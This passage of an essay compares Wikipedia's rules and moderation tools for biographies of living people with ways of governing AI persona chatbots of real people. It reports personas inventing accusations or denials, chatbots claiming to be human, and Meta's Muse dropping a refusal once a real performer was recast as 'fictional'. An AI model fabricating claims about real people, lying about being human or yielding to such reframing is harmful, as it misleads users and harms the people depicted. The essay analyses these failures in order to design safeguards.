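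Both sides could find support in the policy. The accused was not a public figure, and no court had convicted him. But the advice on private people's names depends partly on whether the press has already published the name widely, and by early September it had. Leaving the name out was easy to defend in the first days but became harder as coverage grew, because the omission protected him less and made Wikipedia look partisan to readers who had seen the name elsewhere. The best remaining argument for omitting it is that a Wikipedia article stays near the top of search results long after news coverage ends, even when a prosecution fails.

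The editors could compromise by describing the attack and saying that the police had arrested a man, without naming him. They also called the article "Killing of Iryna Zarutska", which doesn't imply that anyone is guilty of murder. But a persona of the accused has to name him. Users would ask whether he did it, and the model would invent a confession or a denial while he was waiting for trial. Platforms can therefore apply Wikipedia's crime rule to a private person facing charges only by not having a persona of that person.

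### Do the rules favor the people they protect?

Removing doubtful claims quickly might make articles too flattering, because people complain about unfair criticism far more than about unfair praise. *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information* (Kalla and Aronow, 2015) tested for this bias in Wikipedia articles about US senators.

Researchers ran four experiments in the summer and fall of 2014. For each senator, research assistants found one positive and one negative fact reported by a reputable news source but missing from the senator's Wikipedia article. One positive fact was that Heidi Heitkamp had given about $8,000 of her salary to charity during the 2013 government shutdown, and one negative fact was an accusation that another senator had misled voters about health insurance. The researchers added one of the two facts, chosen at random, to each article and timed how long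 it lasted. In two of the experiments, they also randomized whether to include a citation.

Other editors were 36% more likely to remove a negative fact about a senator than a positive one within 12 hours, and 29% more likely within three days. Online raters had judged the two sets of facts equally relevant, so relevance doesn't explain the gap. Editors were also 64% more likely to remove an uncited fact than a cited one within four hours, and this difference was larger for senators who faced reelection that year. But even when the facts had good sources, editors removed negative ones faster than positive ones.

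To test whether the living-persons policy explained their earlier result, Kalla and Aronow repeated the experiment on the pages of 151 former senators, some alive and some dead. They found no significant difference in how long positive and negative facts lasted, though the positive ones were removed slightly sooner. The policy protects living former senators as much as serving ones, so its text can't account for the earlier result. Kalla and Aronow acknowledge that editors may apply it more cautiously to senators in office. Serving senators also have staff and supporters with a reason to watch their pages, though the experiment doesn't show that these people made the removals.

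The results are twelve years old and concern some of the most closely watched biographies on the site, so they reveal little about how editors treat an article on a little-known novelist. They do show that a community can have neutral rules and apply them in favor of powerful people. According to Wikipedia's essay on avoiding harm, the policy's drafters dropped "do no harm" because they were also concerned about neutrality.

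*Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2026), a more recent comparison, offers weak evidence about sourcing. It compares 1,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles with articles of the same title in Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025 and writes with its language model. Wikipedia had 34 citations per 1,000 words and Grokipedia had 22. News and academic works made up 70% of Wikipedia's citations but only 41% of Grokipedia's. User-generated content, such as Reddit threads and personal blogs, made up 6.6% of Grokipedia's citations, nearly five times Wikipedia's share. Grokipedia had also started citing itself, a form of circular reporting, with 269 such citations across 29 articles.

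The Wikipedia articles with the most citations were mainly political biographies. Mehdizadeh and colleagues name the living-persons policy as one possible reason but say their design cannot confirm it. The policy looks like a weak explanation, because the top five subjects (Vladimir Lenin, Joseph Stalin, Nelson Mandela, Muammar Gaddafi and Fidel Castro) are all dead, and Lenin and Stalin died decades before Wikipedia existed. The article on Kenzō Shirai, a living gymnast, has 29 citations, among the fewest. The simpler explanation is that historians have written a great deal about Lenin. Comparing living and dead subjects on both sites, as the researchers suggest, would be a much better test.

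### Can a language model apply the rules?

A persona platform produces far too much text for people to read, so a language model would have to do most of the checking. *Seeing Like an AI* (Ashkinaze, Guan et al., 2024) tested this with Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Three models were given a mix of edits that Wikipedia's editors had flagged as biased and the neutral versions that replaced them. The best setup classified 64% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Including the policy in the instructions made no significant difference.

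The models relied heavily on loaded words to identify bias. They marked a sentence as biased because it contained "hypocrite", although the sentence only reported that an advertisement had used the word about Barack Obama. This is a serious mistake for anyone applying the living-persons policy, which often depends on whether a sentence makes an accusation or reports someone else's.

GPT-4 did better when Ashkinaze and colleagues asked it to fix the biased edits. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but these made up only 37% of its removals, and it also added many words. In one case, an editor had deleted only the word "unfortunately", while the model rewrote much of the sentence. Ordinary readers still preferred the model's version, and rated it more neutral about 70% of the time.

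Those models are very old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current ones. Newer models have done well on related tasks with precise rules. *WikiSTAR* (2026) had models label the changes in edits to scientific articles, such as whether an editor had added a reference. It scored them on F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.69 with a one-sentence definition of each label and 0.82 with detailed rules and examples. The smaller GPT-5-mini improved from 0.66 to 0.83. Both were much worse at noticing when an edit had changed an article's scientific story. GPT-5.4 scored only 0.61 on that label, even with the detailed rules.

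Mehdizadeh and colleagues also used Gemini Flash 3.6 to sort citations into types, such as news, opinion and user-generated content. Claude Opus 5 provided a second opinion, and two people checked a sample. In the 135 cases where the two models agreed with each other and so did the two people, Gemini's answer matched the human one 134 times. When the models disagreed, the people usually did too. A large part of applying Wikipedia's sourcing rules is telling a newspaper report from a blog, which a current model can evidently do.

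Judging whether a source supports a claim is harder. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight models on a deliberately difficult set of citations, only 18% of which supported the claims they were attached to. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.65 to 0.75, too close together to show which model was best. Judging neutrality may be even harder to automate. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) advises researchers not to assume that language models can do it. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026) had four models rate articles about politicians, and they also had to study how much the ratings depended on the model used.

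In March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, Wikipedia's editors barred text generated by language models from new and existing articles, including those about people (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a model to polish their own writing, but they must check the result because a model can change a text until the cited sources no longer support it, according to the guideline reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors interviewed for *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) also complained about puffery and invented facts, especially on obscure subjects, which include nearly every private person.

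### Why a persona's reply is an unsourced quotation

A site made up of written pages can easily borrow Wikipedia's rules. By January 2025, a wiki run by the Rossmann Group had copied the living-persons policy almost word for word, changing "biographies" to "Person Articles". A persona platform could copy the same text into its terms, but rules for creators' text would govern very little of what users read there, because so few creators write a character definition.

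A persona of a singer might tell a user who asks about her former manager that he stole from her. The answer reads as a quotation from the singer. Wikipedia requires a citation for every quotation, and this one can't have one because she never said it. It accuses the manager, a living person with the same protection as the singer. It also doesn't qualify as something the singer has published about herself, because it makes a claim about someone else and isn't authentic.

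The problem is even clearer with sexual orientation, which Wikipedia's editors don't report until the person has publicly identified themselves. If a persona of the singer says to a user that she is gay, it fabricates the statement that the editors require from the singer herself.

The burden of proof also can't fall on the persona's creator, who didn't write the line about the manager, or on the user, who only asked a question. A Wikipedia editor who adds a claim has usually read it somewhere and can be asked where, but the model may have picked up its claim from a news story, a novel or nowhere in particular. In practice the burden has to fall on the platform, which chose the model and can change its instructions.

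For *LLMPEDIA*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three families of models generate roughly 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked a sample of the claims against Wikipedia and selected websites. The evidence supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted about 1%, and could not settle the remaining 30.5%. That isn't bad by an ordinary standard of truth, but under the living-persons policy, editors would have to remove every contentious claim in the unsettled 30.5%, including the true ones. Personas probably do worse than these articles did, because the model has to stay in character and hold the user's interest, and a creator can pick a subject missing from the model's training data.

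Wikipedia requires immediate removal only for contentious material, and a platform can draw the same line. A persona doesn't need sources for small talk. If the singer's persona claims to love pancakes, it hardly matters whether she does. The platform should concentrate on replies about crime, health, sex, religion or money, on accusations against other people, and on invented political positions.

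### Four ways to limit what a persona says

One remedy is for the persona to answer contentious questions only from statements the subject has made. The platform would give the persona a file of interviews and speeches and have it quote them with a link. This would suit a classroom persona of a central banker, since central bankers publish a lot and choose their words carefully, but personas of most other people would have almost nothing to quote.

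The platform would also need to check the links. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) reviews earlier work by Wu and colleagues, who tested seven models and found that the cited sources did not fully support 50–90% of their responses. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. Current models are probably better, but newer models have scored poorly at checking citations, so the platform shouldn't assume that the problem has gone away. The review also describes a 2026 study in which van Dort and Heuss looked inside a model that retrieves documents before it answers. They found that whether the model attached a citation was separate from whether the statement came from the cited passage, so a citation is weak evidence of where a statement came from. The platform should show the subject's exact words and mark them as a quotation,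 because users can't tell which words are hers once the model rephrases an interview in the first person.

Another remedy is for the persona to refuse to discuss crime, health and sex. This rule is simple to explain and would stop many of the worst replies, although users will look for ways around it, as the test of Meta's Muse with a "fictional" copy of a real performer showed. The larger drawback is that it would benefit people such as a senator convicted of bribery, whose persona would chat about her childhood but refuse to discuss the bribes. A blanket refusal would build into the software the same kind of bias that Kalla and Aronow measured among volunteers. Wikipedia's rules are meant to avoid this by treating public figures differently. A platform could likewise refuse these subjects for low-profile people who have agreed to a persona, and allow well-documented matters for people in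 public office.

The persona could also break character when a contentious question comes up and report, in the third person, what reliable sources have published. This option is closest to Wikipedia's practice because it replaces an invented quotation with a summary, though it still depends on finding good sources and representing them accurately. Users may find the change of voice jarring, and frequent changes would spoil a satirical persona. They shouldn't happen often if the platform keeps its list of contentious subjects short.

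Labels are the easiest remedy to add but the least effective, because they don't change the reply. The persona may also contradict the label. In November 2026 the legal scholar Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, asked chatbots on several companion services whether they were human. An Oscar Wilde persona on Character.AI answered, "I am quite human, I assure you". On Nastia, one chatbot claimed to be "fully flesh and blood", while another admitted that it was not quite human. Pi, a general-purpose assistant, replied that it was an AI.

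These were only a handful of conversations, so they can't show how common such answers are. Few users will conclude that Wilde is alive, and his answer works as a joke. The same answer from a persona of a living singer could mislead people, particularly a lonely or confused user who asks sincerely. Reuters had already found Meta's celebrity chatbots insisting that they were the real people. Pi's reply shows that a company can get its chatbot to answer the question honestly. Any persona of a living person should do at least that, and do it in the conversation itself, where a screenshot will capture it.

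### A politician's alleged affair

Under Wikipedia's rules, editors may report a well-documented allegation that a politician had an affair, together with the politician's denial, but may not write that the affair happened. If they can't find several reliable third-party sources for the allegation, they should leave it out.

Now a user opens a persona of that politician and asks whether the story is true. The table shows whether some possible replies would follow Wikipedia's rule, in this case and in one where no newspaper has reported an affair.

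| Reply | Major newspapers have reported the affair | Nobody has reported an affair |
|---|---|---|
| Confesses in the first person | Fails: presents an allegation as fact | Fails: invents the affair |
| Denies it in newly invented words | Fails: invents a quotation, even if a real denial exists | Fails: invents a denial of something nobody has alleged |
| Stays in character and changes the subject | Makes no false claim, but leaves out a documented scandal | Passes, if the reply doesn't hint at guilt |
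| Drops character and reports what is published | Passes, if it includes the denial and the sources support it | Passes, if it says only that it has found no reliable report |

The invented denial can do harm even though it agrees with what the politician has said, because real denials are often narrow. A politician who has said "I did not have an affair with a member of my staff" has not ruled out an affair with someone else, and may have chosen the words carefully. A model that turns this into "I have never been unfaithful" attributes to the politician a broader claim that a later story could show to be false.

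A satirical persona would probably change the subject, and here the parody of a senator who dodges every question does no great harm. A platform that permits political satire should accept that reply. The same reply would be a poor answer from a persona that a school or news site offered as a source of information, because a voter who asked about the scandal would learn less than from the first paragraph of a newspaper story.

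The third-person reply is the best of the four when the user wants to know what happened, but it should leave out some things the newspapers printed. If the other person in the alleged affair is a junior aide who has never sought attention, the reply can usually omit the aide's name, as a Wikipedia article could. It should also leave out the politician's children.

Users will also ask a persona about affairs they have made up. If someone writes, "Tell me about the weekend you spent with your driver," a model that is good at role-play will tend to go along and add details, such as a hotel. On Wikipedia, another editor can remove an invented claim and ask whoever added it for a source. A chat has no other editor, so the persona has to reject the premise before it says anything else.

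## Checking pages and personas before the public sees them

The false biography of John Seigenthaler went live as soon as its author saved it. Wikipedia's volunteers have since added several checks close to publication, but most still happen soon after the text appears. Only one holds an edit back until somebody approves it, and English Wikipedia uses it sparingly. Persona platforms have a harder job because most of what a persona says is generated after the persona is published.

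### Patrols, filters and bots

In 2017 English Wikipedia extended Wales's ban on creating articles without an account to cover new accounts. Newcomers can still write drafts, but to publish an article directly they need an account that is at least four days old and has ten edits.

The article then joins a queue for new-page patrol. The patrollers are administrators and experienced editors with a special permission, according to Wikipedia's new pages patrol page. They can mark an article as reviewed, tag its problems, move it to draft or nominate it for deletion. Until one of them has reviewed it, the article carries a hidden tag that signals search engines not to list it. English Wikipedia's editors voted for this in 2012, according to *Unreviewed new articles on English Wikipedia should be marked as noindex*, a request on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site's software tracker. Anyone with the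 link can still read the page, but someone who searches the web for the person's name shouldn't find it.

By default, the tag stops applying once an article is more than 90 days old, and search engines may then list it, according to Wikipedia's page on controlling search engine indexing. The false text about Seigenthaler was up for 120 days, so under today's rules it could have appeared in search results for its last month even if every patroller had missed it. Patrollers can miss articles when the queue is long. In September 2023, 11,300 articles were waiting for review, according to the patrollers' *New pages patrol/Newsletter*.

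Patrollers look at new pages, so they may not see an accusation that somebody adds to an old biography. Edit filters check those edits for patterns like swear words or passages in capitals. A filter can warn the editor, flag the edit for others or block it. If the edit gets through, a program called ClueBot NG may recognize it as vandalism and undo it. Researchers estimated in 2013 that vandalism would stay up about twice as long without the bot. But these tools probably wouldn't have stopped the false sentence about Seigenthaler and the Kennedy assassinations, because it was grammatical and contained no swearing.

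### Locking a page

When several people keep damaging a page, an administrator can protect it by limiting who may edit. The following levels in Wikipedia's protection policy matter most for biographies.

| Level | Who can edit | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| Pending changes | Anyone, but most readers don't see edits by new or unregistered users until a reviewer accepts them | Rarely edited pages with repeated vandalism or living-persons violations |
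| Semi-protection | Accounts at least 4 days old with at least 10 edits | Persistent vandalism by new or unregistered users |
| Extended confirmed protection | Accounts at least 30 days old with more than 500 edits | Pages where semi-protection has failed, and some contentious topics |
| Full protection | Administrators only | Disruption by experienced accounts |

Wikipedia administrators generally may not protect a page before trouble starts, and then they must choose the lowest level of protection and the shortest time that will stop it. The few exceptions include the site's front page and the article featured there each day.

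In *Protection from Evil and Good*, Ruprechter, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) examined about 127,000 requests for page protection that editors made between 2012 and early 2023. Administrators granted about two-thirds of them, most often for a week. Fewer than 1% of English Wikipedia's pages are protected at any given time, but in 2022 those pages drew about 15% of all views and 56% of views of each day's thousand most popular articles. Protection does nothing for an obscure biography that one person has quietly falsified, because nobody has noticed any disruption there.

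### The plan to review every edit about a living person

In January 2009, vandals changed the articles on two living US senators, Robert Byrd and Edward Kennedy, to say that they had died. Jimmy Wales urged English Wikipedia to adopt Flagged Revisions, software that German Wikipedia had introduced the year before. It shows readers the last version of an article that a trusted editor has approved and puts newer edits by untrusted users in a queue. That August, the press reported a plan to use it on articles about living people.

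Editors backed a trial by four to one in a poll that March but didn't start it until June 2010. It was meant to last two months but continued without a clear mandate until they ended it in May 2011. In December 2012 they brought the tool back permanently as pending changes, which administrators turn on for individual pages after trouble has started. A November 2016 proposal to extend it to all biographies of living people met such strong opposition that the discussion closed early, according to the timeline on Wikipedia's information page on pending changes.

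*Challenges in restructuring community-based moderation* (Tran, Take and colleagues, 2024) draws on 67 long documents from these debates and interviews with seven people who knew the system well. English Wikipedia's editors concluded in 2009 that they didn't have enough people to check edits across hundreds of thousands of articles. Many also disliked the idea of dividing a site that anyone could edit into reviewers and people who waited for them, and newcomers would no longer see their work appear at once.

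Editors also disagreed about what reviewers should check. One imagined a vandal writing that somebody's daughter was a porn star and citing a magazine that isn't online, and asked whether the reviewer should find out if the magazine exists. Wikipedia's guidelines on reviewing pending changes describe a quick check for vandalism, copyright violations, breaches of the living-persons policy and other obviously inappropriate content. A reviewer doing that quick check would catch a false report of a senator's death, but could easily accept a plausible lie that cites a source. The small scale keeps the queue short, and it was empty on February 19, 2026.

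German Wikipedia, by contrast, reviews edits to all its articles. After a year's trial, its editors voted 905 to 362, with 33 abstentions, to keep the system. Editors earn automatic approval of their own work after about 300 edits. By 2022 the edition had nearly 20,000 reviewers, and the median wait for an edit by someone without an account was two hours. Russian Wikipedia had about 2,400 reviewers and a median wait of more than 13 days.

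Some smaller editions were slower still. In the statistics Tran and colleagues collected, half the pages with edits awaiting review on Ukrainian Wikipedia had been waiting for about 27 days or more, and one in twenty for over five months. A queue like that can hurt the person it is meant to protect, because readers keep seeing the old version until the edit is reviewed, even if the edit corrects a mistake.

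### What the evidence says about checking first

The best evidence comes from *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers. It covered 17 language editions that had turned on Flagged Revisions, including German, Russian, Albanian and Interlingua. The researchers compared the twelve months before the switch with the twelve months after, and tested for a sudden jump or a change in the trend. Because the editions vary widely in size, the researchers expressed each change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much a figure usually varies within that edition.

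The researchers counted an edit as bad if another editor later undid it. The number of bad edits that readers could see fell by 1.78 standard deviations for people without accounts, by 1.76 for people making their first edit with an account, and by 1.27 across all editors. These effects are very large, but they partly follow from the definition, since an edit rejected in the queue never becomes visible. They do show that reviewers were catching bad edits rather than approving everything.

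Review didn't measurably improve what people submitted. Editors undid about the same share of newcomers' work as before, despite the theory that contributors would take more care if they knew somebody would check. A platform that starts reviewing personas shouldn't count on people submitting fewer bad ones.

The switch seemed to do little harm to participation. Edits by people without accounts fell by about 0.6 standard deviations, but edits by new account holders showed no such drop. The researchers also checked whether nearly two million newcomers edited again within 60 days. Review lowered the return rate by a statistically significant but very small amount, about 2% for new account holders whose first edits were never published. The study could have missed moderate effects, because it could reliably detect only changes of about 0.4 standard deviations or more in the activity of a whole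 edition.

The study also didn't measure whether articles were true. If a reviewer accepted an edit that added an invented arrest to a novelist's biography, and nobody ever undid it, the study counted it as a good edit. The results are strong evidence that review hides crude vandalism about living people, but weak evidence that it stops careful lies about them.

Despite these results, the Wikimedia Foundation stopped installing Flagged Revisions on new sites in 2017. The software was in poor condition, and many people believed that it drove newcomers away. An administrator who also worked for the Foundation told Tran and colleagues that asking coworkers for data to support that belief had turned up only "a feeling it's bad". When Hungarian Wikipedia's administrators temporarily switched the system off in 2017 to see if more newcomers would stay, they saw no noticeable difference.

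Locking, or "protecting", pages has less impressive results. Ruprechter and colleagues paired 24,154 articles that administrators had agreed to protect with similar articles they had declined to protect, then tracked the quality of both groups for 13 weeks. On average, protection made almost no difference. Low-quality articles got slightly worse, probably because protection also kept out people who would have improved them. High-quality articles seemed to do a little better, but the reported gain for week-long protections was not statistically significant. The researchers scored quality using features such as length, headings and references, so a libelous article with those features would score well.

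Protection may also change how many people work on a page. *Peer-Produced Moderation* (Ajmani, Vincent and Chancellor, 2023) reported a dramatic drop in editors on protected articles about internet culture. But in a later summary of the research, GroupLens (2023), a lab at the University of Minnesota, reported that the number of editors changed a lot after protection, rising on some pages and falling on others, and that the researchers couldn't predict which.

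### What persona platforms check at creation

Character.AI runs a simple keyword filter meant to stop slurs and profanity in the text that creators enter. Kieserman and colleagues confirmed that the filter works at least some of the time. They also reported to the company a chatbot whose creator had described it as a "pedophile", but it was still on the platform several months later.

That word should have been easy to catch. A persona of a real teacher is much harder, because its creator may have typed only her name and "Good morning, class. Sit down." Nothing in that text is a forbidden word, so the filter would need a way to identify her as a real person. Her name may not be in the name field either, because many creators put several characters into one chatbot, such as a whole family or classroom. A chatbot called "Year 9 Maths" could have the names of three real people in its greeting.

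Chai, a rival platform, published a more ambitious method. *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023) describes how a creator picked keywords such as "bubbly", uploaded a picture and chose a name. Before releasing the persona, Chai fed it thousands of old conversations and sampled its replies. A classifier labelled each reply safe or unsafe, and Chai discarded the persona if too many were labelled unsafe. Another classifier checked the picture.

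The company had little evidence that the persona test worked. It measured the share of words in each day's conversations that were sexual, violent or hateful, and reported that the share fell after major updates in 2022 and 2023. Those updates also changed the underlying model, so it's unclear how much of the fall, if any, came from the persona test. The framework doesn't check whether a persona depicts a real person, so a polite persona of somebody's ex-girlfriend would presumably have passed.

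Still, Chai was right to test what personas say in conversation, because the best way to find out what a persona will say is to talk to it. A platform could ask every new persona that might depict a real person a set of questions about crime, health, sex and money, and see whether it invents answers. Current models could ask the questions and do most of the grading. They would miss some problems, but they would check the persona's replies, while a keyword filter on the creator's text does not.

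### How many reviewers it would take

If a reviewer needs two minutes to read a persona's name, picture and greeting and decide whether to allow it, they can review 240 personas in an eight-hour day. At that rate, reviewing Character.AI's 18 million chatbots would take 300 people a year, with each working 250 days.

Starting with the most popular characters takes far less work. In the sample that Lee and Joseph collected, about 48,000 characters drew more than 80% of the chats. One reviewer could read those in 200 days, or ten reviewers in four working weeks. The sample covered only about three million of the 18 million characters, though. If 1.6% of the full set drew a similar share of chats, there would be 288,000 characters to check, which would take a still manageable 1,200 reviewer-days.

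New personas would keep arriving. If users had made the 18 million at an even pace over four years, that would be 18,000 per working day. Checking each for two minutes would take 75 full-time reviewers, a serious expense for a platform that is about to sell for $32 million. Two minutes is only long enough to read the greeting. If reviewers spent ten minutes on each persona so that they could talk to it, the work would take five times as long and require 375 reviewers to keep up.

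Reviewing chatbots by popularity would miss the teacher whose pupils made a chatbot of her, because her chatbot would be far down the list. Kieserman and colleagues found that the median chatbot in their sample of popular ones had exchanged about 28.8 million messages with users, compared with a median of 796 in their random sample.

### Letting a name or a photograph trigger the review

A platform could instead send a persona to a reviewer whenever it seems to depict a real person, however few people use it. This suits personas better than checking all of them or acting only after problems arise. Wikipedia's editors approved a similar idea, called "deferred changes", in 2016. Filters, bots and a machine-learning model would have held suspicious edits for human review, while all other edits went live as usual. Nobody finished the software, and by November 2017 the project was dormant.

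Names are a good way to flag celebrities for review, because a program can compare them with a list. No such list exists for private people, and it would be alarming if a chatbot company compiled one. The program could flag anything that looks like an ordinary full name, but creators often give invented characters ordinary names. If it flagged a fifth of Character.AI's chatbots, reviewers would have 3.6 million to read, or 15,000 days' work. For many of them, such as "Emma Clark, strict maths teacher", reviewers still couldn't tell whether the person was real.

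A photograph is often better evidence that a persona depicts a real person, since someone inventing a character has less reason to use a snapshot of a woman in a school corridor. But AI-generated portraits can look like photographs, and many fictional characters have one. A reviewer could search the web for the picture and find it on the school's staff page. Matching faces automatically would catch more of these personas, but the platform would need a database of private people's faces, which would be a worse intrusion than many of the personas it would prevent.

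The two signals work better together, and adding a third, such as a named school, employer or town, helps further. The platform should also ask creators whether the character is a real person. Malicious creators will lie, but many mean no harm and will answer honestly, which leaves reviewers fewer unclear cases. A lie would also make it easier to justify banning the account later.

Until a reviewer has decided on a flagged persona, the platform should let only its creator use it. Hiding it from search isn't enough, because pupils would share the link in a group chat. That approach works tolerably for Wikipedia, where the main worry is a stranger looking up somebody's name. The Wikipedia evidence suggests that a short wait drives few people away, but editing an encyclopedia differs enough from role-play that a platform should measure this for itself.

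Platforms could also adopt a rough equivalent of semi-protection by letting only established accounts publish personas of real people. This would stop someone who signs up in anger and builds a persona of an ex that evening, but not the teacher's pupils, who may have used the site for months.

### Personas that have no page

All of these checks require a page or persona to review before it is published. Meta's assistant Muse acted out a sexual scene as Vanniall, the performer in Cole's November 2026 report for 404 Media, in a private chat, and nobody published anything. Only the model's own behavior, or any filter Meta runs on its replies, could have prevented it.

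Better recognition of real people wouldn't have helped, because earlier in the same conversation Muse had correctly described who Vanniall was and where she worked. It had also brought up an interview in which she criticized Meta for letting Muse have sexual conversations while restricting human performers. Muse refused to invent her consent until she was reintroduced as a fictional character. That was the weak point, though one test by one person can't show how often Muse drops such a refusal.

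Meta can look for that weakness before it releases a model, much as Chai tested personas. Testers would ask the model to play many real people, some famous and some obscure, and would get the person's permission for any sexual scene. Whenever the model refused, they would try again with the person lightly disguised as a fictional character to see whether it still refused. They would need to repeat the tests after every significant update, because a new version may not refuse the same things.

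## Removing a page or persona and keeping it removed

Some false or cruel pages get past Wikipedia's patrollers, and some personas will get past any check that a platform runs before publication. Wikipedia has five main ways to delete a page and one way to challenge a deletion. Anyone can ask for a deletion, but only an administrator can carry it out or reverse it.

| Route | Who decides | Ground | Time |
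|---|---|---|---|
| Speedy deletion | One administrator | A listed ground, such as an attack page | Often minutes |
| Summary deletion under the living-persons policy | One administrator | A badly sourced or slanted biography that nobody can readily repair | Immediate, with discussion afterwards if someone asks |
| Seven-day rule for unsourced biographies | An editor tags, an administrator deletes | No source of any kind | Seven days |
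| Ordinary proposed deletion | An editor tags, an administrator deletes | Any reason that nobody seems likely to dispute | Seven days, unless someone objects |
| Deletion discussion | Editors debate, an administrator judges the consensus | Usually lack of notability | About a week, sometimes longer |
| Deletion review | Editors debate, an administrator judges the consensus | A faulty process or important new information | About a week, after the deletion |

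### The quick routes and the slow ones

Wikipedia's criteria limit speedy deletion to pages with no practical chance of surviving a deletion debate. An unsourced page that is negative in tone qualifies if it has no acceptable earlier version, and an administrator may block its creator immediately. The false article about John Seigenthaler would probably have been deleted this way if someone who knew the rule had read it.

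The public can't read deleted articles, so researchers have to save copies before they're deleted. Gelley (2013), in *Investigating Deletion in Wikipedia*, checked the list of speedy-deletion candidates about every twelve minutes from October to December 2011. The sample held about 2,500 articles that administrators had deleted, mostly for lack of notability or as advertising. Editors had nominated 47% of them within ten minutes of their creation and 90% within a day. The figures are old and don't cover attack pages separately, but they show how quickly volunteers can nominate a page when the grounds for deletion are clear.

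Deleting pages that quickly can drive away new editors. Gelley cites earlier research showing that people whose first edit created an article were more than six times as likely to leave immediately if somebody deleted it.

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy allows administrators to summarily delete biographies that aren't pure attacks. Suppose an article on a surgeon has three paragraphs of malpractice rumors from a web forum and one about the surgeon's training. If nobody can readily rewrite it and every earlier version is just as bad, an administrator may delete the whole page first and let editors discuss it later. The administrator should be prepared to explain the decision, by email if the material is sensitive. Editors who object should keep in mind that the administrator may know something they don't.

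Ordinary proposed deletion is much easier to stop, because anyone can remove the tag. An editor who still wants the page gone then has to open a deletion discussion, where editors debate whether to delete the page, keep it, merge it into another article or replace it with a redirect.

According to Wikipedia's deletion review page, editors can take the result to deletion review if they think the process went badly wrong, if they have found significant new information, or if they want to challenge a ban on re-creating a page. When the page is about a living person, the debate may repeat whatever made the page harmful. The policy therefore advises against long public arguments over sensitive personal details, and editors may blank the discussion once it is over.

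Administrators can still read a page after deleting it, which makes appeals possible but means one of them could leak it. In 2007, an administrator briefly lost the role for seeming to offer a deleted article to a Washington Post reporter. The Signpost reported that it was a misunderstanding, partly over a pronoun. The administrator had been thinking of giving the text to the woman it described. A persona platform would need to keep deleted personas for appeals too, and it should limit which employees can open them.

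### Deleting AI-written pages

In August 2025 Wikipedia's editors added a speedy-deletion ground for AI-generated pages. A chatbot can produce a plausible article in under a minute, while a deletion discussion takes a week. An editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt ‘Speedy Deletion’ Policy for AI Slop Articles* argued that the site needed a way to delete bogus content as quickly as people could generate it.

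The ground for rapid deletion applies to pages that could only plausibly have come from a language model and that nobody seems to have reviewed properly, according to Wikipedia's WikiProject AI Cleanup. Administrators look for leftovers from the chatbot's reply, such as "Here is your article about…", which suggest that the submitter didn't proofread the text, as heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy* explains. References to works that don't exist also count. Administrators don't have to judge whether the prose sounds machine-written.

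A slightly more careful submitter can delete the telltale phrase. Editors made deleting it less useful in March 2026 by banning AI-generated text. Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the ban, was worried about scale and told Adair that an AI agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day".

By June, Wikipedia also had a guideline on presumptive removal of AI-generated content, which lets editors undo a series of one person's contributions without reviewing each one. They can do this if the person is blocked for AI use, has become inactive or has agreed to a cleanup, or if editors have reached a consensus on a noticeboard. The contributions must also match the timing and pattern of edits that very likely came from a model. If the person was the only significant author of an article, another editor can tag it, and an uninvolved administrator can delete it after five days. Anyone may object, but they must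 then check all the text and its sources, fix any errors and take responsibility for the result.

This would work well against a persona creator who has published forty chatbots of classmates. Once a moderator had confirmed that a handful of them broke the rules, the platform could hide the rest and leave the creator to justify each one. It would be too harsh on someone with a single bad persona among hundreds of invented characters, so the platform should also copy the requirement of a matching pattern.

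### The bulk deletions of January 2010

Attack pages and chatbot leftovers are easy to recognize, but the largest fight over deleting biographies was about unsourced pages that mostly looked harmless. In January 2010, English Wikipedia had roughly 50,000 biographies of living people that cited no sources, according to The Signpost (2010).

An administrator called Rdm2376 began deleting unsourced biographies that no editor was watching and nobody had edited for at least six months. Scott MacDonald, another administrator, deleted biographies that had been unsourced for at least three years, and others joined in. One critic counted more than 500 deletions. Two administrators blocked Rdm2376, though neither block lasted, and Jimmy Wales publicly supported the deletions.

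Another editor took the matter to the Arbitration Committee, which received 76 statements before passing a motion. In it, the committee called the deletions a reasonable use of administrators' discretion and commended those who had made them, but urged them to be "less chaotic" in future. It reminded the administrators who had interfered that enforcing the living-persons policy "takes precedence over mere procedural concerns". It also granted an amnesty to anyone who had overstepped the rules and recommended a community-wide discussion of what to do next.

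In that discussion, 470 editors wrote more than 200,000 words, according to the closing statement of Wikipedia's request for comment on unreferenced BLPs. Some wanted every unsourced biography deleted on sight. They argued that an article left unsourced for years would probably never get a source, and that people only look for sources when someone threatens to delete the page. Their opponents replied that most of these articles were accurate and uncontroversial. They said many came from newcomers who hadn't known how to cite anything, and that the biographies that caused real trouble often had sources already.

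The opponents were probably right about most of the 50,000. An article without sources can still be accurate, even though readers can't check it. But their preferred approach of leaving such pages up and improving them over time had produced the backlog. A small survey described in *New Georgia Encyclopedia, BLPs, Ombudsmen, and more* (Phoebe, seresin and colleagues, 2010) suggests that waiting for subjects to complain would not have worked either. Two bloggers contacted the subjects of 26 randomly chosen biographies, and 15 answered. Only eight of them had known that the article existed, and four judged it significantly inaccurate or unfair.

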